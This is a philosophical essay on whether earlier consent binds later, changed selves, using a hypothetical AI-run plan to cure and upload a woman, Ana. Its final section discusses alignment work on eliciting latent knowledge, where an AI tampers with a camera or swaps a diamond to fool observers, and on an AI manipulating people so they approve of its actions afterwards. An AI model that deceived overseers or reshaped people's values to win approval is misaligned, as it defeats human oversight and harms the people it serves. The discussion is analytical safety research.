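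White says that psychological change does not affect the symbolic value of choice. That would explain why overruling Ana at 40 about her own future still seems insulting, even if she is bad at predicting it. But in year 100 the upload will also be a competent adult, and the AI would insult her just as much by treating a century-old decision as settling how she must live.

### Wilkinson's identity-relative paternalism

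If the person who bears the consequences is relevantly like somebody else, other people may have grounds to stop the chooser in advance. Wilkinson (2023), in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, draws this conclusion for medicine. He starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits interference with a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The principle depends on a sharp line between self and others, and Parfit's account of identity blurs that line. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit concluded that it is wrong to do to one's future self what it would be wrong to do to somebody else, and that others ought to prevent it.

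Wilkinson's clearest example is John, who is 50 and healthy. In his twenties, John was briefly obsessed with a novel whose hero makes decisions by rolling dice. He rolled dice to decide whether to complete an advance directive refusing resuscitation if his heart ever stopped, and he followed the result. He registered the directive with his doctor and never looked at it again. Now he collapses at a party. Wilkinson stipulates that John was competent when he signed, so on a conventional view the guests and doctors should let him die. But suppose there were no directive, and John's husband Michael, having just read the same novel, rolled a die and told everyone not to call an ambulance. They should obviously ignore him. Wilkinson thinks the two cases are similar because John at 50 is now distant enough from the John who rolled the dice.

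One could argue that psychological distance should not matter, because harm is equally bad whenever it happens. This would support what Wilkinson calls time-neutral paternalism, which would forbid people to harm themselves at any time in ways that they may not harm others. Wilkinson accepts that the moral reasons against causing harm do not vary with distance, but he argues that a person's self-interested reasons weaken as her later self becomes more distant. When the later self is close, the person's judgement about her own good deserves deference even if she is probably mistaken. When the later self is distant, strong impartial reasons to prevent harm can outweigh her self-interested reasons. This step relies on Parfit's later view that the two kinds of reason are comparable, though only imprecisely. Someone who thinks, as Henry Sidgwick did, that they are not comparable at all could give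 priority to autonomy however distant the later self is.

Wilkinson narrows the principle in response to a further case. Abel will probably die without part of his brother Cain's liver, and Cain refuses to donate. Cain may be acting wrongly, but nobody would operate on him by force. In the final version, others should prevent people from doing something to their distant future selves only if it would be justified to prevent them from doing it to other people. This would not allow doctors to force a caesarean on a woman who insists on a dangerous home birth, even if motherhood or bereavement will change her profoundly. But it would permit a rule that directives stop being binding after a certain period unless the patient reviews them. Doctors would then treat an expired directive much like the opinion of a close relative, which they consider but may overrule.

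In one of several replies published with the article in the Journal of Medical Ethics, Garstman, de Jong and Bernstein ask whether the principle would prohibit self-sacrifice. Their example is Beth, who wants to donate a kidney. Her later self will have one kidney and a somewhat higher risk of kidney failure. Since it would be right to stop Beth from taking a stranger's kidney, the principle seems to imply that it would be right to stop her from giving her own, which would be far too much interference. A defender could answer that the immediate risks of surgery fall on a self who is very close to Beth, and that even her distant self has more connection to her decision than a stranger would. But if Beth changed enough, those connections would be too weak to answer the objection, and it is hard to believe that living donation is permissible only if the donor's personality will remain stable.

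Saunders, in *Paternalism, with and without identity*, presents a dilemma. If the two selves are different individuals, interference may be permissible, but it is no longer paternalism. If they are the same individual, it is paternalism, but the claim that they are distinct can't justify it. Saunders acknowledges that Parfit's rejection of all-or-nothing identity may offer a way out. Wilkinson also says he could equally well have called such interference something other than paternalism, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

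*Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, by Schantz, raises an objection that is more troublesome for Ana: the principle gives contradictory instructions when both options may harm a future self. Ana's cure might be such a case. If she accepts it, a later self loses the restlessness that Ana values, and if she refuses, a later self goes on being ill, so the principle might require the AI to prevent both. It is sensible to compare the harms, but the principle as Wilkinson states it does not explain how to do so, or who should decide when people disagree about whether restlessness is worth having.

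Another awkward result, which Wilkinson himself points out, is that the principle gives less reason to stop a choice that would soon kill someone than one that would leave her alive but damaged. A distant self who never exists suffers no harm, so the principle could justify refusing Ana a plan that would make her miserable in year 1,000 but give no reason to stop her from ending her life tomorrow.

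### Experiments on who counts as the same person

These arguments often appeal to what seems natural to say, for instance that the nobleman's wife has lost the man she married. Psychologists and experimental philosophers have tested what people do say, and Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2022) review much of this work in *Experimental Philosophical Bioethics of Personal Identity*. When researchers asked participants how much the loss of various traits would make someone a different person, changes in moral character had the largest effect, ahead of memory loss. Relatives of real patients answered similarly. Those caring for someone with frontotemporal dementia, which often alters moral behaviour, were more inclined to see a different person than relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease or with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement.

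The direction of the change matters as well as its size. In *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia describes his earlier study based on the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an explosion that drove an iron spike through his head. In one version Phineas changed from kind to cruel, and in the other from cruel to kind. The changes were equally large, but participants were more likely to judge that he was still the same person when he had improved.

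Tobia then tested a case about rights. John has given brain scans, genetic material and reports of his memories to a laboratory, and only he may ask for their destruction. After a car accident, surgeons transplant part of another brain into him. He wakes up with the opposite moral character and wants the laboratory to destroy everything. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (he was the same person and could have the data destroyed) to 7 (he was a different person and could not). The average was 2.77 when a cruel John had become kind and 3.80 when a kind John had become cruel, a medium-sized difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants leaned slightly towards letting him decide even after the change for the worse.

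The experiment cannot show whether people think that authority depends on identity, because both of the available answers presupposed this. Participants had to side with either Art, who thought that the patient was the same person and so had the right to destroy the data, or Bart, who thought that he was a different person and so did not. They could not answer that he was a different person who should have the right anyway, or the same person who had lost it.

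Researchers have since used similar methods to study addiction, deep-brain stimulation and, in a 2020 experiment by Earp, Stephen Latham and Kevin Tobia, whether directives seem valid after neurodegeneration. In the addiction studies, American participants rated a character who became addicted to drugs as closer to "a completely different person" than to "completely the same person", mainly because they thought his moral character had got worse. Earp and colleagues caution that participants in this field have come overwhelmingly from Western, educated and rich societies, and that many of the stories involve brain transplants, magic pills or other things that nobody has experienced.

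Such results give a reason to distrust some intuitions, though even with better samples they could not settle who has authority over whom. Suppose the nobleman's story were reversed, so that a hard-hearted young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away, then becomes a socialist in middle age and asks her to release him. Few people would say that the man she married has died and that she must keep her promise to him, even though his values have changed as much as they did in Parfit's version. If the original story is persuasive partly because the husband gets worse, it is weaker evidence that loss of connectedness alone can cancel his power to release her. Tobia recommends a similar check for advance directives, in which anyone who thinks a patient has changed too much for her directive to apply asks whether an equally large improvement would have the same effect.

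The check applies directly to Ana, since her plan is supposed to improve her. People who reason as Tobia's participants did would probably be more willing to say that a wise and healthy upload is still the same person than to say so of Margo. If authority followed their judgements, Ana's old approval would keep more of its force over later selves who had changed for the better, even though those selves are the best able to decide for themselves.

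### Ana after ten, a hundred and a thousand years

On the invented figures used earlier, about 3,470 of Ana's 5,000 present connections remain after ten years. Even if the cure removed a thousand more, about half would be left, so her approval at 40 should still have considerable force at 50. On Wilkinson's account, the AI should normally defer to her about the cure even if it thinks she is making a mistake. A sudden change of temperament calls for more care than ten years of ordinary change, but becoming placid is not a great harm. For comparison, the same rate of loss would leave roughly 2,000 connections after twenty-five years, about the gap between the two Johns.

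In year 100 about 130 connections remain. If authority depends on connectedness, Ana's approval at 40 now carries little more weight than the opinion of a well-informed relative. This goes further than Dworkin's principle, which would stop the AI from overriding the upload's objection but might let it continue if she had never considered the matter. On the weakening view, Ana's old approval would be too weak to let the AI continue even then, so the AI would have to ask a more recent self. It could ask regularly, as doctors already encourage patients to review their directives. If each self approved only the next ten years of the plan, every approval would cover a period in which most of her connections survived.

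Renewing consent does not help with irreversible steps. Dworkin's argument seemed to let an AI claim Ana's consent for every such step it completed in the first week. Wilkinson's principle solves part of this problem because it depends on which self will be harmed, not on when the act takes place. Suppose Ana agrees in the first week to a modification that will prevent the upload from ever revising her aims. It would be right to stop Ana from doing this to a stranger, so there is a case for the AI to refuse. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, reaches a similar result without making a self's moral worth depend on when she lives. She holds that a present self may pursue long-term plans but must preserve whatever a later self would need in order to live by different principles. For example, a young athlete may train for a professional career if she also gets an education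 that would let her leave it.

By year 1,000 the expected number of surviving connections is far below one. If Ana's authority comes only from connectedness, she has none left, and the AI must treat her plan's effects on that person as it would treat effects on anyone else. But Parfit never said how much weight continuity should have. The chain of continuity is unbroken and does not fade as connectedness does, so it might preserve some small authority for Ana however much time passed. A defender of that idea would have to explain why an indirect link gives her any say. An unbroken chain of parents and children would also link Ana to her remote descendants, and nobody thinks this allows her to consent on their behalf.

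## The view that the later self has the last word

According to the weakening view, the more a later self has changed, the less old agreements bind her. But people may withdraw their consent within a day, when they have hardly changed. This suggests a simpler position, that the later self decides because the next step is about to happen to her, however little she has changed since agreeing.

This view can mean two things. One is that if Ana objects to a step before it takes place, her objection overrides any consent she gave earlier, which is close to ordinary medical practice. The other is that if Ana approves of a step afterwards, her approval can make it permissible even if she never agreed to it. This second claim is far more controversial, since an AI that relied on it could act without her consent and seek her approval later.

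### Taking back consent

In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) asks why people can take back consent at all. In his example, Alfred has long wanted an earring and arranges for a friend to pierce his ear, but on the day he loses his nerve and says no. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve at such moments and will later say that the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to pierce his ear. Dougherty's slogan is that present dissent trumps past consent.

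Promises work the other way. If Alfred had promised to help his friend move house, he could not release himself by announcing that he had changed his mind. Autonomy doesn't explain why consent should be different, because last week's decision was also Alfred's own, and he would be ruling himself if his friend followed it. Psychological distance doesn't explain it either, because Alfred is so closely connected to himself a week ago that even Parfit would count them as one self. If we divided his life into much shorter stages and gave each the right to refuse on its own behalf, last week's Alfred could not bind today's Alfred by a promise.

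Dougherty concludes that the explanation lies in the rule that people may withdraw consent, not in any feature that all such refusals share. He compares this rule with one that would make initial consent irrevocable. The present rule lets people use what they learn and correct their mistakes. Irrevocable consent would help them make firm plans, but they can already do much of that by promising not to withdraw. Mistakes could also be worse if consent were irrevocable. A patient who loses her nerve under the present rule may miss an operation that would have helped her, whereas someone who once told his lover to come in whenever he liked could not, under the alternative, keep him out after a bitter separation. Dougherty thinks this favours the present rule, though perhaps not decisively.

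He puts more weight on how easy the rule is to follow. A doctor can ask a patient what she wants now, but may have to rely on fallible memories to find out what she agreed to last year and on what conditions. This part of the argument is weaker for an AI, which could keep an exact recording of what Ana said at 40. The argument from flexibility is stronger in Ana's case than in Alfred's, because a mistaken consent could govern her for centuries.

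Dougherty's principle does not cover binding contracts, and other considerations, such as someone's safety, can outweigh a refusal. The refusal must also be "well-formed", which excludes the refusal of a patient who agreed to surgery without anaesthetic but begs the surgeon to stop because she is in agony. The philosopher Andy Egan imagines a harder case, in which the song of "Subtle Sirens" leaves Ulysses calm and rational but makes him want to stay and listen. Dougherty thinks the sailors would in effect be kidnapping him if they kept him tied up. When he asked the audience at a philosophy conference, 27 people disagreed with him and 10 agreed.

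Like the song, Ana's cure will change what she wants and leave her perfectly rational. But the song's effect is temporary, and the sailors can expect Ulysses to thank them once the ship has passed the island. Ana's new temperament is permanent, so the AI could not expect her to recover her old wishes and be grateful. Someone who sided with the sailors could therefore still let Ana at 50 refuse the next stage.

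Dougherty does not assume that consent can be given after the act. He invites readers who believe it can to strengthen his principle so that present dissent overrides future consent too. He adds that a rule that gave force to future consent would be hard to use, because people are bad at predicting what others will say.

### Consent after the event

In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) argues that later consent can have the same moral force as earlier consent. This argument could apply to emergency research, where a patient arrives unconscious and doctors have no time to find out what she wants. If the consent she gives on waking could justify what they did, they would not need to appeal to paternalism or to a guess about what she would have said.

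Critics have called the idea incoherent. Peter Gardner objected that consent, like permission, applies only to the present or the future. Donald VanDeVeer argued that a person has a right until she gives it up. If doctors infringe a patient's right on Monday and she gives it up on Friday, she still had it on Monday, and it is unclear how giving it up later could change that.

Chwang answers that consent, whether given before or after the act, expresses an attitude of not minding. Someone who doesn't mind an act, in his sense, gives up any claim to compensation for it and any right to press charges. Being glad about an act is different. Suppose hoodlums knock a traveller unconscious, and the plane she would have boarded explodes. If she is very glad that they did it but still demands compensation, she has not consented. Consent also doesn't require wanting the act. A graduate student cited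 a draft of Chwang's article and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no wish for the citation, but he didn't mind it and said so. Having that attitude after the event is not mysterious.

This shows that later consent is a coherent attitude, but it doesn't fully answer VanDeVeer. A right not to be touched is different from a claim to compensation for having been touched. When a patient gives up the claim on Friday, the doctors owe her nothing further, but that doesn't mean they were entitled to operate on Monday, since people often decide not to pursue someone who wronged them.

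Chwang also considers what happens if lightning kills the patient before she can give the consent that the doctors expected. He replies that bad luck can affect earlier consent too, for instance if someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed. If morality depends on what actually happens, both kinds of consent depend on luck, and if it depends on reasonable expectations, neither does. But Chwang accepts that on the second view the doctors may act because their expectation is justified, and the later consent itself has no moral force. An AI that acted on this basis would be relying on its own forecast, and it might have made the forecast come true by changing Ana's mind.

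The most disturbing objection concerns a man who has sex with women despite their refusal because he correctly expects their attitude to change afterwards. Chwang replies that people picture these women as glad, which is not the same as consenting, and says that the man was arguably permitted to proceed if they truly did not mind. That is very hard to accept. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that the man acts wrongly, and proposes that sex needs special rules under which a refusal outweighs consent given at another time. Changing someone's temperament seems at least as intimate as sex, so a similar rule ought to cover Ana's cure. If she refuses at 40, the AI could not justify curing her on the grounds that she won't mind at 50.

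Later consent is more plausible when nobody could have asked. If Ana were unconscious and would die within the hour, it would matter that she would almost certainly not mind being rescued. But her survival and her known wishes would already be good reasons to rescue her.

### Being glad afterwards

Even if later approval cannot give permission for a step, it might still show that the step was right. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) examines deciding to do something because you expect to be glad you did it. This reasoning often works well. One evening Harman was choosing between writing her paper and going to a film, and she realised that the next day she would be glad to have written. She would be glad because writing was the better choice, so her future gladness was good evidence of what to do.

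Suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is considering having a child. She knows that if she does, she will love the child and be glad that he exists. Harman thinks this gladness will be real and entirely reasonable, even if the mother recognises that her life would have gone much better had she waited. But it gives the girl no reason to conceive now. The mother's gladness is reasonable because she loves a particular child, and the girl does not yet have a child to love.

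The reasoning fails because it assumes that a person should prefer now whatever she will reasonably prefer later, provided she has not become a worse judge. Harman says that a similar principle may hold for beliefs, since they aim at the truth both now and later, and a better-placed future self is like an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change as a person's attachments and character change. Choosing whichever option will produce the stronger gladness does not help either. A mother of four who can barely cope might be more intensely glad to have had a fifth child than to have refrained, because love stirs more passion than prudence, even though she and her children would all be worse off.

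Harman also applies this to changes of character. A man who likes his own laziness and his habit of challenging authority considers joining the army reserves in peacetime. He knows that the army would make him tough and respectful, and that he would then value these traits. Harman thinks he should not enlist on the strength of that later approval. Ana is in much the same position. At 50 she may be glad of the cure because she has become attached to her placid character and cannot identify with the restless woman she would have been. Harman says that both of these reasons for being glad defeat the inference from gladness to good advice. The inference is much stronger if Ana is glad simply because she no longer suffers from the disease.

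Predicted regret may be a more useful guide than predicted approval. Harman leaves open whether someone can reasonably regret a choice that was best in every way she should care about. If no one can, an AI that foresaw that Ana would reasonably regret the cure would learn that the cure was not best in every such way. It might learn very little from foreseeing that she would be pleased.

### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

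Another argument for deferring to later selves is that earlier ones don't know enough. The American philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it both teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have found out otherwise, and changes some of the things she most cares about. Her examples in *Whose Preferences?* include having a first child, fighting in a war and gaining sight after lifelong blindness, and becoming an upload would surely be another.

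Under standard decision theory, people should give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Ana cannot do this by imagining how each life would feel, because she has no idea what being an upload is like. She also has to decide whether to use her present values or the ones she would acquire. On Paul's account, she may have no higher-order preference that stays constant through the change and settles the conflict.

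Doctors already face a version of this problem. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, describe a 55-year-old patient whose surgeons removed a cancer from the tongue and rebuilt part of the mouth. The surgeons had explained in depth how the operation would affect eating and speaking, and the patient was satisfied. Six months later the patient still agreed that the warnings had been adequate but felt disappointment and resentment that were hard to put into words. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon argue that doctors must either treat such a choice as normal and supply information that the patient may be unable to use, or treat it as transformative and have no way of telling whether they are helping the patient choose well.

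One reply is that patients can learn from other people. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman can decide rationally whether to become a mother by relying on what others tell her about the value of the experience. She considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad that their own children exist. Ana would have to be just as careful with the testimony of contented uploads, and there may be no witnesses for the later centuries of the plan.

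Another reply is that consent never required so much knowledge. A commentary on a BMJ blog points out that patients need to understand and weigh the relevant clinical information, but do not need to know exactly who they will become. This seems right about whether consent is valid. If Ana understands that nobody can tell her what being an upload is like, and still wants to become one, the AI does not wrong her by going ahead. But her consent is poor evidence that she will want to remain an upload or let anyone copy her. The upload will know what that life is like, so it makes sense to leave such questions to her if they can wait. She might be less able to compare it with her old life, which she may barely remember.

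### Walsh and Persad on dementia

In *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, Walsh (2020) uses Paul's idea to defend the present wishes of patients with dementia. The example is Mrs Black, a real woman diagnosed with mid-stage dementia at 85. She could no longer recall her relatives' names and faces, but her nurses found her exceptionally happy. When she developed a dangerous bacterial infection, her carers wanted to treat it, but her son pointed out that she had a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she became unable to recognise her family.

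Doctors are often reluctant to follow a directive that would harm a contented patient, and Walsh thinks philosophers should take this reluctance seriously. If dementia is a transformative experience, Mrs Black could not have known when she signed her directive what living with dementia would be like. The preferences she has acquired since are legitimate products of the experience, and doctors ought to give them weight. Paul finds this very plausible. She adds that families should not blame themselves for failing to reconcile the two sets of wishes, because there may be no fact about what the patient prefers that holds both before and after the change.

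Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, replies that giving present preferences *some* weight is compatible with giving the directive more. He also rejects the appeal to what doctors do, since doctors commonly fail to discuss costs and treat some groups of patients with bias, and nobody takes that as a guide to ethics. He does not accept that life with dementia is beyond imagining, because a few dementias are reversible and people who recover could report what it was like. He adds that, in any case, someone may reasonably not want to be transformed, or not in that way.

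Persad also points out that Ronald Dworkin's argument is about severe dementia, in which patients seldom make clear requests, while Mrs Black and Walsh's other patients could still say what they wanted. He thinks that even Dworkin could honour such a patient's request for pain relief. Persad had already accepted on a BMJ blog that a patient who is still the same person, and has enough capacity left, may be able to overrule her own directive.

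Persad is right that transformation alone does not show which self's wishes should prevail. If the earlier Mrs Black could not imagine being content with dementia, the later one may be equally unable to understand why it once horrified her. Walsh's conclusion also needs the claim that the person whose life depends on the decision should have more say in it. But the dispute about capacity has little bearing on Ana's case, because her later selves will be able to reason. Persad's and Walsh's views are close when the later self has that ability.

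### How people judge for others and for themselves

Members of the public seem to give later selves more say than most bioethicists do. Toomey, Lewis and colleagues tested this on 1,445 Americans aged 18 to 51 in *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*. Each participant thought about themselves, a close friend or a stranger called Robin. They read that people sometimes lose substantial cognitive abilities and then develop an illness that is fatal without treatment. Those thinking about themselves or a friend said whether that person would want treatment in that situation, while the researchers assigned Robin's preference at random.

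Participants then watched a 30-second time-lapse film of nature, to suggest that many years had passed. In the second half of the story, the character had Alzheimer's disease, usually could not recognise relatives, and now wanted the opposite of what he or she had wanted before. Participants decided whether doctors should treat the illness. They also judged whether the character was still his or her "true self", meaning the person he or she is deep down.

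| Person in the story | Would treat when patient now wants it | Would withhold when patient now refuses | Still the true self (now wants treatment) | Still the true self (now refuses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% | 75% | 59% |
| Close friend | 77% | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| Oneself | 59% | 54% | 51% | 53% |

Most participants sided with the present wish in every condition, although the patient no longer had the capacity to decide in the usual legal sense. They did so less often when the patient was their own future self. Participants who thought the patient was still the true self were more likely to grant a present wish for treatment. When the patient now refused treatment, this link appeared only if the patient was a stranger.

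Toomey and colleagues used a convenience sample. They also never told participants that the earlier wish was in writing, and a written wish might have carried more weight. They described patients who now wanted treatment as happy and those who refused it as depressed, so some participants may have been responding to the patient's mood rather than the wish. This difference in mood cannot explain why participants answered differently for themselves and for others, because the descriptions were the same in all three cases.

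The gap matters for a plan like Ana's because the AI would be deciding about somebody else. If it copied how most people judge strangers, it would side with her later selves more readily than many people want for themselves. Ana at 40 might reasonably object. But the upload could answer that Ana has trouble seeing the upload as a real continuation of herself only because she is imagining that later self from so far away.

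### Irreversible steps

The main difficulty for this view is that a later self can veto only what has not yet happened. Euthanasia is the extreme case because it leaves no later self to object or approve. The woman in the Dutch case, whom Wijsbek calls Mrs Cornel, confirmed her directive a year before the doctor acted on it.

Requiring the agreement of everyone who will live with a result would be too strict. In another of Dougherty's examples, Jessica has recently become a hipster and asks a friend for a fashionable tattoo. The friend knows that she will eventually regret it, but Dougherty thinks he may go ahead if she will enjoy it for long enough. If the older Jessica's dissent counted as a veto, tattooing would be impermissible, and so would many operations. But if her dissent doesn't count, the earliest self who can take an irreversible step has the last word on it, and such steps may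 be the most important parts of Ana's plan.

Giving later selves a veto might even encourage Ana to take irreversible steps early. Persad warns that if doctors stopped honouring directives, people would find more drastic ways to bind themselves, such as choosing an assisted death sooner. Ana might likewise ask the AI to upload her and fix her aims within a week because she expected a later self to object. Wilkinson and Viganò's restrictions on what people may do to their future selves would rule out fixing her aims, but not every irreversible step.

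The AI could reduce the problem by dividing the plan into stages and asking whoever exists at the start of each stage for consent. Ana at 40 would decide about the cure, but she would leave the decision about copying to the upload, who will know what it is like to be software. Ana could also consent on the condition that the AI copies the upload only if the upload actively agrees, not merely if it fails to object. Staging does not protect Ana against gradual drift. If a thousand years are divided into ten-year stages, each of the hundred selves might accept a modest change, although Ana at 40 would have rejected the total. The cure might also make her so placid that she accepts whatever the AI suggests next.

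Another remedy is to make steps reversible where possible, or at least to try them first. Suppose a drug could give Ana the placid temperament for six months. She would learn what it is like before committing, which removes part of the difficulty that Paul describes. The AI could ask her opinion during the trial and again after the drug wore off. If she liked the change both times, her consent to the permanent cure would be much better informed. If she liked it only while she was placid, it would be hard to say which answer should count, but the AI would have a reason to wait.

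Even if a change can be reversed, there is still the question of who may order the reversal. If Ana at 50 wants to stay placid, her refusal overrides the instruction she gave at 40 to change her back. The AI could also store a copy of the upload before each major change. Running that copy later would bring back an earlier version of Ana, but the Ana who had lived the years since then would not get them back.

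A later self might still be entitled to help after a step that nobody can reverse. Jessica cannot demand compensation from a friend who gave her the tattoo she asked for, so Ana's continuations would probably be entitled to help only if it had been promised in advance. The company that runs the AI could promise Ana at 40 to provide for any of them who minded what the AI had done. That would give their judgement some practical effect without giving them a veto.

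Waiting can be irreversible too. If Ana puts off the cure, the disease may do damage that no later treatment can repair, and if it kills her, there will be no later self to consult. The AI therefore cannot protect her later selves just by leaving things as they are. It would have to compare how much each option, including delay, would limit their choices. Putting off copying for a year limits the upload's choices very little, but putting off treatment for a worsening disease might take away most of the choices that the delay was supposed to protect for Ana.

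## AI proposals that pass decisions to later or wiser selves

An AI that asks each of Ana's selves for consent still has to act before most of them exist, and its actions now affect which of them ever will. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have suggested that an AI could act now on a prediction of what a later or wiser person would decide. Their proposals differ over how to identify that person. Ana might become her through many small steps, choosing each successor herself, or the AI might directly work out what an idealised Ana, who will never exist, would want.

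### Choosing who decides next

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an Alignment Research Center paper mostly about another problem, sets out the step-by-step version. In the paper's main example, an AI guards a diamond. It chooses its actions by predicting what a camera will show and how much people will like the picture. Some of those actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The people watching cannot see the tampering, but the AI's calculations must somehow reflect it, or the AI could not predict the picture so well. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the AI to report such facts honestly when asked.

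In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues consider how people could use an honest AI if they had one. Its honesty would cover only plain questions that people can understand, such as whether a diamond is still there. Judging the distant future might take concepts nobody has yet, so people couldn't just ask the AI which future is best. Instead, a person judges only what would happen to her over the next 24 hours. She picks the possible person she would most trust to decide next from all the futures the AI is considering, usually a version of herself from tomorrow. That person picks another, and this repeats many times. The AI then takes the action it predicts the final delegate would like best. This is a form of *indirect normativity*, in which people specify a process for working out what is good instead of specifying what is good.

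Suppose that on Monday the AI is considering whether to start Ana's cure. It shows her several predictions of how her Tuesday could go. In one, she has had the first dose and is feverish by evening. In another, she has spent the day talking to people who have had the cure, and has eaten and slept normally. She asks whether anyone drugged her or lied to her that day, and the AI says no. She picks the version of herself who talked to those people, because she would trust that Ana's decision more. She can make this choice without judging whether a placid temperament would be good for her over a century.

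At the second step, the AI predicts whom Tuesday's Ana would pick, since she does not exist yet and cannot be asked. After a day with former patients, she picks a Wednesday Ana who has taken a drug that imitates the new temperament for a few hours. At the third step, Wednesday's Ana still feels unusually calm and is not sure this is good for her judgement, so she passes the decision to her sister, which the procedure allows. If the procedure stopped there, the AI would do on Monday whatever it predicted the sister would like best. With thousands more steps, the last delegate might have had centuries to learn about lives like the upload's.

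Only Monday's Ana has said anything, and the other choices are predictions rather than acts of consent. The procedure can set the AI's goal, but Tuesday's Ana can still refuse the dose when the AI offers it.

Ana doesn't need a theory of identity to make her choice. Christiano and colleagues discuss the ship of Theseus, a puzzle about a ship whose owners gradually replace every plank. They want the AI to distinguish between the possible reasons why the ship looks the same, but care little whether it is the same ship. Likewise, the AI must be able to tell Ana whether the woman on Tuesday resembles her because she is Ana after an ordinary day, or because somebody kidnapped Ana and made a double. This requirement resembles the condition in psychological accounts of identity that continuity must have the right kind of cause.

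The proposal depends on four assumptions. The first is that the AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open. The second is that people accept a future in which AI systems mostly do the basics, by present moral standards, until later people work out what is good. The third is that the AI can reason at a basic level about what people want and what they will say. The fourth is that the people in the chain are reasonable and understand their situation.

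The second assumption fits Ana's case poorly. Treating a worsening disease is surely one of the basics, but her treatment also changes her temperament, so the AI cannot treat her without settling a question it was supposed to leave to later delegates.

On the third assumption, Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI can do well enough by keeping people safe and gathering resources for them, because almost any later self would be unhappy to be powerless. The AI would not need to predict in detail what a person in year 1,000 would think.

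### The bucket brigade and gradual drift

One objection is that if each delegate chooses slightly badly, the errors may add up and leave the last delegate a poor judge of anything. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life depends on the same kind of chain, which they call a "bucket brigade". People make choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow, and then rely on their later selves to choose well. With an AI's help, people can still be as cautious as they were before. Christiano and colleagues admit that the process may not lead anywhere good, but they see little hope of a solution from anywhere else if future people, with all the tools they will be able to build, cannot work out what to do.

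This is a fair answer about mistakes, but Ana could also lose most of her connection to her present self without anyone making a mistake. Suppose she chooses a delegate once a month, each delegate keeps 99 per cent of the previous one's psychological connectedness to Ana at 40, and the losses compound. After *n* steps, the share left is 0.99ⁿ, which is 89 per cent after a year and 55 per cent after five years. After ten years, or 120 steps, it is about 30 per cent, even though each delegate was almost exactly like the next and approved of her.

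The multiplication is an assumption made for illustration, and nobody has measured such a rate. If each delegate instead protected the same 60 per cent of the original connections, and only the rest faded at this rate, 72 per cent would remain after ten years. The assumed rate is about three times as fast as the daily forgetting in the earlier example.

Even so, approving each step separately gives Ana little protection. To keep 90 per cent of her connectedness for ten years, she would need monthly steps that each lost less than 0.09 per cent, and she could hardly tell such a step from one that lost 1 per cent. She could do better by setting a limit on the total change and having the AI compare each proposed delegate with Ana at 40 as well as with the previous delegate. But then Ana at 40 would be restricting people to whom she was barely connected, which is the kind of authority that Parfit's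 argument gives reason to doubt.

The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose Ana's temperament moves one unit each month, towards either restlessness or placidity. If the direction is random, most of the changes cancel out, and after 120 months she will typically be about 11 units (the square root of 120) from where she started. If every change is towards placidity, she will be 120 units away. In ordinary life, jobs, friends and accidents push people in different directions. An AI that selects which futures to consider could push the same way every time, perhaps only because placid people are easier to keep safe and happy. The comparison with ordinary life is reassuring only if the AI's selection doesn't consistently favour one direction.

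### Judging before the event

Ana gives approval in *foresight* if she judges a predicted future before the AI acts, and in *hindsight* if she judges it after living through it. Hindsight has the advantage that she knows how things turned out, but if the AI's success depends on what people say afterwards, it can succeed by changing the people. An AI that aimed to please Ana at 50 would do as well by making her easy to please as by giving her a good life. If Ana at 40 judges the prediction instead, she can see that the AI would make her easy to please, and object. The AI has not yet carried out the plan, so the plan cannot have altered the values she judges it by.

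However, foresight works only for changes that Ana can recognise. She can see whether Tuesday's Ana has eaten, but not whether a conversation on Tuesday will slowly alter what she cares about. Christiano and colleagues imagine a man who watches a ten-second advertisement from a brilliant marketer whose only goal is more paperclips. Five years later, he decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends his time making them. He could never have noticed anything wrong. The kind of honest AI they have in mind would not warn him either, because he does not understand how the advertisement works on him and so cannot distinguish its effect from chance.

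They propose to avoid this by averaging over all the futures that seem equally good to the man now. Before he watches anything, he has no strong preference among the many advertisements he might see, and in nearly all of the resulting futures his later self thinks a world of paperclips would be bad. Suppose Ana could have any of 100 conversations on Tuesday, all equally attractive to her. After 97 of them she would come to oppose mass copying, and after three she would want a million copies of herself. An AI that could choose the conversation might pick one of the three and then cite her approval. Averaging over all 100 removes most of the benefit of picking one of those three.

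Averaging can also give the wrong answer. In another of their examples, people slowly go mad unless the air is close to what they evolved to breathe. If most of the futures that the AI considers have unfamiliar air, the average verdict comes mostly from people who have gone mad. Their proposed remedy is to let a future count for more than the average if it closely resembles the conditions in which people have always lived. This suggests keeping Ana in a familiar environment while she thinks about the cure. It gives little guidance about the upload, who will live in conditions unlike any that human minds have adapted to. Averaging also does nothing about an influence that Ana can see. She knows that the cure will change her temperament, so futures with and without it look different to her, and she has to choose between them.

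Later delegates need a further safeguard because the AI will rely on them to judge matters that Ana cannot understand today. The AI might find it easier to manipulate them into feeling satisfied than to get them what they want. To remove that incentive, Christiano and colleagues separate the person who evaluates a world from the people who live in it. The upload in a future without copies would judge a future with a thousand copies, using the AI's predictions about it. If the AI made the thousand copies content with their situation, their contentment would not raise that future's score.

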